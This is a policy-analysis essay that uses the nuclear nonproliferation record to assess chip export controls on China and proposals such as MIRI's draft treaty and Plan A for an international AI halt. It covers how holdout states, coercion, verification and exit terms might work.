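Goswami's forecast is the most direct attempt to apply the Indian record to chips. In February 2026, he predicted that the controls would severely limit China for a few years while pushing it to build its own industry. He expects China to have chips by 2030 that are worse than the best Western ones but good enough for most civilian and military uses. Within a decade, he expects it to be a more independent and competitive rival, having followed India's path faster because the technology changes faster. He also thinks China might leap ahead with new kinds of computer, such as ones that calculate with light, which he calls a "strategic reversal".

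India's path is an odd example for Goswami to cite against the controls, because he writes that its self-reliance was costly and took decades. The governments denying chips to China would probably welcome it if China followed the same path.

His argument that nuclear technology was easier to control because it changed slowly is also doubtful. Slow change gives a latecomer time to catch up, as Pakistan and North Korea did with old centrifuge designs. Fast change helps a latecomer mainly if it makes the leader's advantages obsolete, and there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and the gap in performance per chip to widen in 2027.

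Goswami is more convincing when he explains how China differs from India. China has a huge home market, strong research and plenty of money, whereas India's nuclear power program was badly underfunded. His claim that Russia is a useful partner is weaker, because China lacks manufacturing equipment and memory chips, and he concedes that Russia is weak in manufacturing.

China can also retaliate, which India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could hardly do. According to Goswami, it produces about 60 percent of the world's gallium and 80 percent of its germanium. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need both, and China has already restricted exports of them. A government that denies China chips therefore has to consider what its own industries would lose. Over several years, concern about these losses could weaken the controls more than Chinese engineering does.

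The forecast for 2030 could still be right, because being "good enough" requires much less than catching up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times Huawei's supply of usable memory in 2026 but only 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. China would still be far behind the leaders, but many military and commercial uses don't need the largest models. China's own chips are already good enough for a training run of 10^24 operations.

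## What does the record predict for states pressed to join an AI halt?

Pressure would probably bring most governments into an AI halt, because few of them can make advanced chips and most depend heavily on the United States or China. Pressure would work poorly on isolated governments, and it could not force China to stop. China already makes enough chips to exceed the limit in the most detailed proposal, so a halt needs its consent. The nuclear record gives the most reason to worry about the last few holdouts. The world has so far lived with nuclear weapons in India, Pakistan and North Korea, but one comparable failure might end an AI halt.

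### How a coalition would press outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

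The United States and China would lead the coalition through a council on which each has a veto. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would need permission for runs above 10^22. Within 120 days, they would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. They would also forbid research that makes training more efficient.

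Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need the coalition's permission to buy even ordinary chips that are fairly modern. They could still rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring, though the coalition might end that too.

If any country began a forbidden project, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

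Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the sanctions on North Korea as precedents. They say that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they work, and admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. In a follow-up post on states outside the agreement, MIRI calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how to deal with such countries. Both are questionable models for a treaty that must not fail even once, since North Korea has about 50 warheads and Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade.

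A 2026 proposal called Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, relies more on offers. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040 (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). The deal would expand to include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. These countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan. He thinks their cooperation "isn't strictly necessary", because no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI.

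Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes more cautiously that NATO members and China sign, while a few weaker states stay out and try to catch up. On LessWrong, a discussion forum, eva b summarises a plan for middle powers to start a coalition without either superpower. The coalition would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, then raise the penalties step by step to full economic isolation.

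### Which governments would hold out?

No government has yet had to choose, so the examples in this table are guesses.

| Kind of state | Possible examples | Closest nuclear case | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent ally | South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands | South Korea and Italy, 1975 | The coalition needs their factories |
| Capable and independent | India, France | India after 1974 | They lack advanced chip factories |
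| Isolated | North Korea, Iran, perhaps Russia | North Korea | It would have to import its chips |
| Rival great power | China | The Soviet Union after 1945 | It can be far behind and still break the limit |

In 1975 Canada told South Korea that it could have a reactor only if it joined the NPT, and within two months the president decided to join. A similar condition on chips would probably persuade most American allies to join a halt. But a coalition withholding chips would need Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory makers and the Netherlands' lithography company, so their governments could demand a lot in return, whereas Canada could withhold its reactor without South Korea's help.

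Taiwan would be the most difficult ally, because China would help run the coalition. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT. That might work, but Taiwan resumed its secret nuclear weapons research in the 1980s, after Washington had recognised Beijing, and it could again doubt American protection if the two governments began managing AI together.

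India would have good reason to object. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before any Indian training run above 10^22 operations, a total that 1,000 H100s can reach in a few hours. China, which fought a war with India in 1962, could therefore block most serious AI research in India. Indian governments accepted decades of nuclear isolation rather than let a neutral agency inspect all their plants, so they would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

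India could refuse in 1974 because it already had a reactor, a reprocessing plant and trained staff. But its national AI program runs on American processors. If India stayed out of the halt, it could keep using the chips it had and look for more efficient training methods, but it would struggle to expand the program. So it would probably bargain for a seat on the council or different inspectors instead of rejecting the halt outright.

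North Korea would be as determined as it was in its nuclear program, but worse equipped. Its first plutonium reactor needed few imports, whereas an AI program would need foreign chips from the start. Its buyers relied on Chinese middlemen, and China would have much more reason to shut them down if China itself feared superintelligence. But China has never been willing to risk North Korea's collapse.

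The draft's last resort, bombing data centres, is also least credible against nuclear-armed states, where governments might most want to use it. Few would risk it against a country with 50 nuclear warheads. Russia has thousands, and it can block any appeal to the Security Council with its veto, which it used in 2024 to close the UN panel on North Korea.

If China stayed outside the halt, it would resemble the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb four years after the United States despite heavy American secrecy. Chip controls have held China back for more than four years, but they could not keep it below the draft's limit.

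### With China or against it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates an AI halt from the American chip controls, which people sometimes discuss as parts of one policy. It rates the risk of war as low if governments agree on a worldwide halt, and high if the American government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, so other analysts might rate it less favourably, but the nuclear cases support the distinction. Italy and Japan were joining a treaty whose rules their allies also wanted, whereas Iran's leaders had to deal with governments that they believed wanted to overthrow them.

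American chip controls could help or hurt negotiations with China. Canada lost its leverage over India when it ended its nuclear help in 1976. But China still wants American chips, and the draft would normally let members sell chips to one another. Joining would therefore end most of the American chip embargo, a real incentive like the restored trade in the 2015 Iran deal, though each chipmaking machine would still need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

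Astral Codex Ten adds that an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race. Finke puts the American lead in models at about seven months. If denial keeps China behind, it may make China more willing to accept a halt, which is the opposite of backfiring. But its lead makes a halt less attractive to Washington, and Chinese officials could suspect the Americans want to stop only while they are ahead.

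Recent AI agreements between the United States and China do not commit either country to limit training. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a new channel for handling AI incidents. In late November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should make major decisions about military AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

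States pressed to join an AI halt might still do so out of self-interest. Critics of a halt argue that each country would gain by secretly continuing, even if all would be better off stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. Much depends on whether a government expects to be able to control a superintelligence. If it does, it has a strong reason to cheat, but if it expects to lose control, it gains nothing by building one first.

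### Would coercion backfire?

Denial may reveal more about the value of AI than it did about the value of nuclear weapons. After 1945 every government knew what a nuclear weapon could do, so export controls revealed little. Governments still disagree about what AI will be able to do. If the United States and China stopped their own companies and threatened to bomb anyone who carried on, other governments would conclude that the technology was extremely powerful. Some would believe the warnings about extinction, but others would believe only that the winner of an AI race could dominate the world, and might start a program they had not previously considered worth the money.

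States pressed to join a halt would also have time to prepare. Pakistan began every stage of its program at once because its planners expected suppliers to stop selling to them, and Huawei stockpiled foreign parts. Negotiations over a halt would be public for months or years, and a government can buy a few thousand chips in one order. Once a government had chips, engineers and its own training methods, the coalition would have little left to withhold. It would then have to tolerate the project or attack it, and an attack could harden the government's resolve, as the Osirak raid seems to have done in Iraq.

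Defenders of coercion can answer that even if denial makes a country try harder, it also makes the task harder, and the added effort may not be enough to compensate. China has spent years and enormous sums on replacing foreign chips and still has a chip shortage. A smaller country that reacted with the same anger would make far less progress.

MIRI adds that outsiders' chips would gradually wear out and become obsolete. It is right about wear, but obsolescence matters less when the limit on training compute is fixed, because a working H100 will do as many operations per second in 2030 as it does now.

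Miller's study and the NPT ratifications of 1975 and 1976 suggest that threats also work best on governments that have not yet invested much. Most governments today have no frontier AI program, so a coalition might never have to punish most of them.

The reply seems stronger for countries without chips of their own. Coercion could make them want advanced AI more without giving them the means to build it. The main danger is that they would look for ways to build it with fewer chips, such as more efficient training. MIRI concedes that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. The argument that coercion would backfire is stronger for China, which has the money, engineers and factories to respond by building more computing power.

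### What changes when the technology is AI

The five recognised nuclear powers asked every other country to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping their own. India and Pakistan both resented this unequal treatment, so an AI halt that also bound the United States and China would remove a good excuse for refusing. Both countries would also be giving something up, which would make their commitment more convincing than demands from a government still racing to develop AI.

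But the equality would be incomplete. Companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit by mid-2025. Those companies could keep using their models, while a newcomer could not train an equivalent one. The United States and China would also keep their vetoes on the council and most of the world's chips. An Indian official could fairly compare this to the NPT, which let five states keep the nuclear weapons they had built before its deadline.

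Members of an AI halt could respond to cheating by resuming development, an option the nuclear powers lacked. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government that discovers a violation in time restarts its own program if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. An agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage is long enough. The threat of resuming development could deter the United States and China from cheating on each other. It would be a poor way to punish a small outsider, because the coalition would be restarting the race it had set out to prevent.

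One defector could also matter more. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that catastrophe is the likely result if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, reducing the number of defectors is not enough, because the coalition needs the number to be zero. Suppose each holdout i has a probability pᵢ of building superintelligence within some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

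P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Policy | Holdouts and their chances | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pressure | Ten at 5% | 40% |
| Pressure wins over half | Five at 5% | 23% |
| Pressure wins over half but hardens one | Four at 5%, one at 30% | 43% |

In the last row, the coalition has persuaded five of ten countries and is slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. Nuclear policy is judged by how many states give up or never start, and by that standard this would look like a considerable success. A coalition would therefore need to worry much more about its most determined opponent than its average one. The nuclear record gives little reason to think refusing exports could raise a country's chances so much, but Osirak suggests that an early air strike might.

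Breaking the limit would not immediately produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a safety margin, and companies had exceeded it many times by 2025 without disaster. The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A inspectors could find 98.5 percent of chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody has yet tried to count chips this way, but if the estimate is roughly right, the coalition would have time to respond to a defector without bombing it at once.

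Delaying superintelligence could also make it less dangerous, because researchers might use the time to learn to control it. Delaying Pakistan's bomb by five years would have postponed the danger, but the eventual bomb would have been much the same. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause in AI might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country could catch up with today's leaders within a couple of years. Pressing that country to join could therefore gain a lot of time.

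The same years could also make enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, the same model would need about 120 after four years at that rate:

10,000 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 123

They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but might have great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. A few years' delay is therefore worth much less if research continues freely outside the coalition. Their ban on efficiency research is meant to slow the decline in the number of chips needed, but nuclear suppliers had little success withdrawing knowledge that was already in libraries.

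### Designing the pressure

The best time to press a government is before it has built much, and for AI that period may be short. South Korea gave up its weapons program about two years after American officials discovered it. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The coalition would therefore need its offers and penalties ready before a government began building, and ideally before it placed large orders for chips.

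Governments could prepare some of this without first agreeing to a halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT and built on the existing export controls. Starting with those controls would save time, but they are aimed largely at China, and China would probably be harder to recruit later if the agreement initially targeted it.

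The obvious reward for joining is access to safe AI. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computers for beneficial work and giving poorer members technical help. Pakistan's experience suggests access should depend on joining, because Pakistan expected American aid whether or not it stopped its nuclear program. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent chips and use AI services by default, so they would already have part of the reward. But cutting off their hospitals and businesses would cause a lot of resentment and add little security, since running an existing model is much less dangerous than training a stronger one. The coalition might do better to reserve cheap, plentiful computing for members.

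The location of the chips also matters. Plan A would put data centres in the countries that join, and a host government could seize them, much as North Korea expelled inspectors and restarted its reactor. If the coalition kept the chips elsewhere and provided access over the internet, it could cut off a cheater in minutes, but members would then depend on foreigners for an essential service. Iran's unhappy experience with Eurodif shows why some would refuse. Scher and colleagues mention switches that could disable the chips remotely. These might allow a compromise if engineers can make them secure.

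Supplier unity would depend mainly on relations between Washington and Beijing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group went more than thirteen years without a full meeting, largely because of a dispute with France. If the United States and China fell out, a government that wanted chips would need only one of them to sell. The most useful part of the middle-power plan is a separate agreement among Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could make the embargo harder to break. The record gives little support for the plan's larger aim of restraining the superpowers, because pressure usually worked when the target depended on the country applying it, and most of these suppliers rely on the United States for protection.

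A government deciding whether to join will want to know how the restrictions would end. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it dismantled its weapons programs, and the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the halt, such as years of success in solving safety problems and broad agreement that the methods work, but leave the details open. Finke finds that none of the comparable treaties specify conditions that would end them completely. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely resume. A date is easy to check, though companies might spend the period preparing to race once it ended. Astral Codex Ten gives another reason for a time limit, that arms-control deals rarely last long enough for an indefinite halt.

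The rules for leaving the agreement need equal care. Scher and colleagues would require a country to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. It would remain open to attack afterwards. These terms discourage casual exits, but a government that feared an outsider was about to overtake it would be more likely to cheat than to disarm first. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members can respond in time if an outsider starts building a large data centre. That is more realistic, but it would give a small outsider considerable power, since building one data centre could start the collapse of the agreement.

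Hidden programs would be the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council has to approve each one unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory, and each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, as the draft expects.

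People with inside knowledge might be more useful than satellites for finding small sites. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA exposed his country's weapons research. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families, protections that nuclear treaties lack. Air strikes could leave the coalition knowing less. The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025, and a government whose data centre had been bombed could move the surviving chips by truck.
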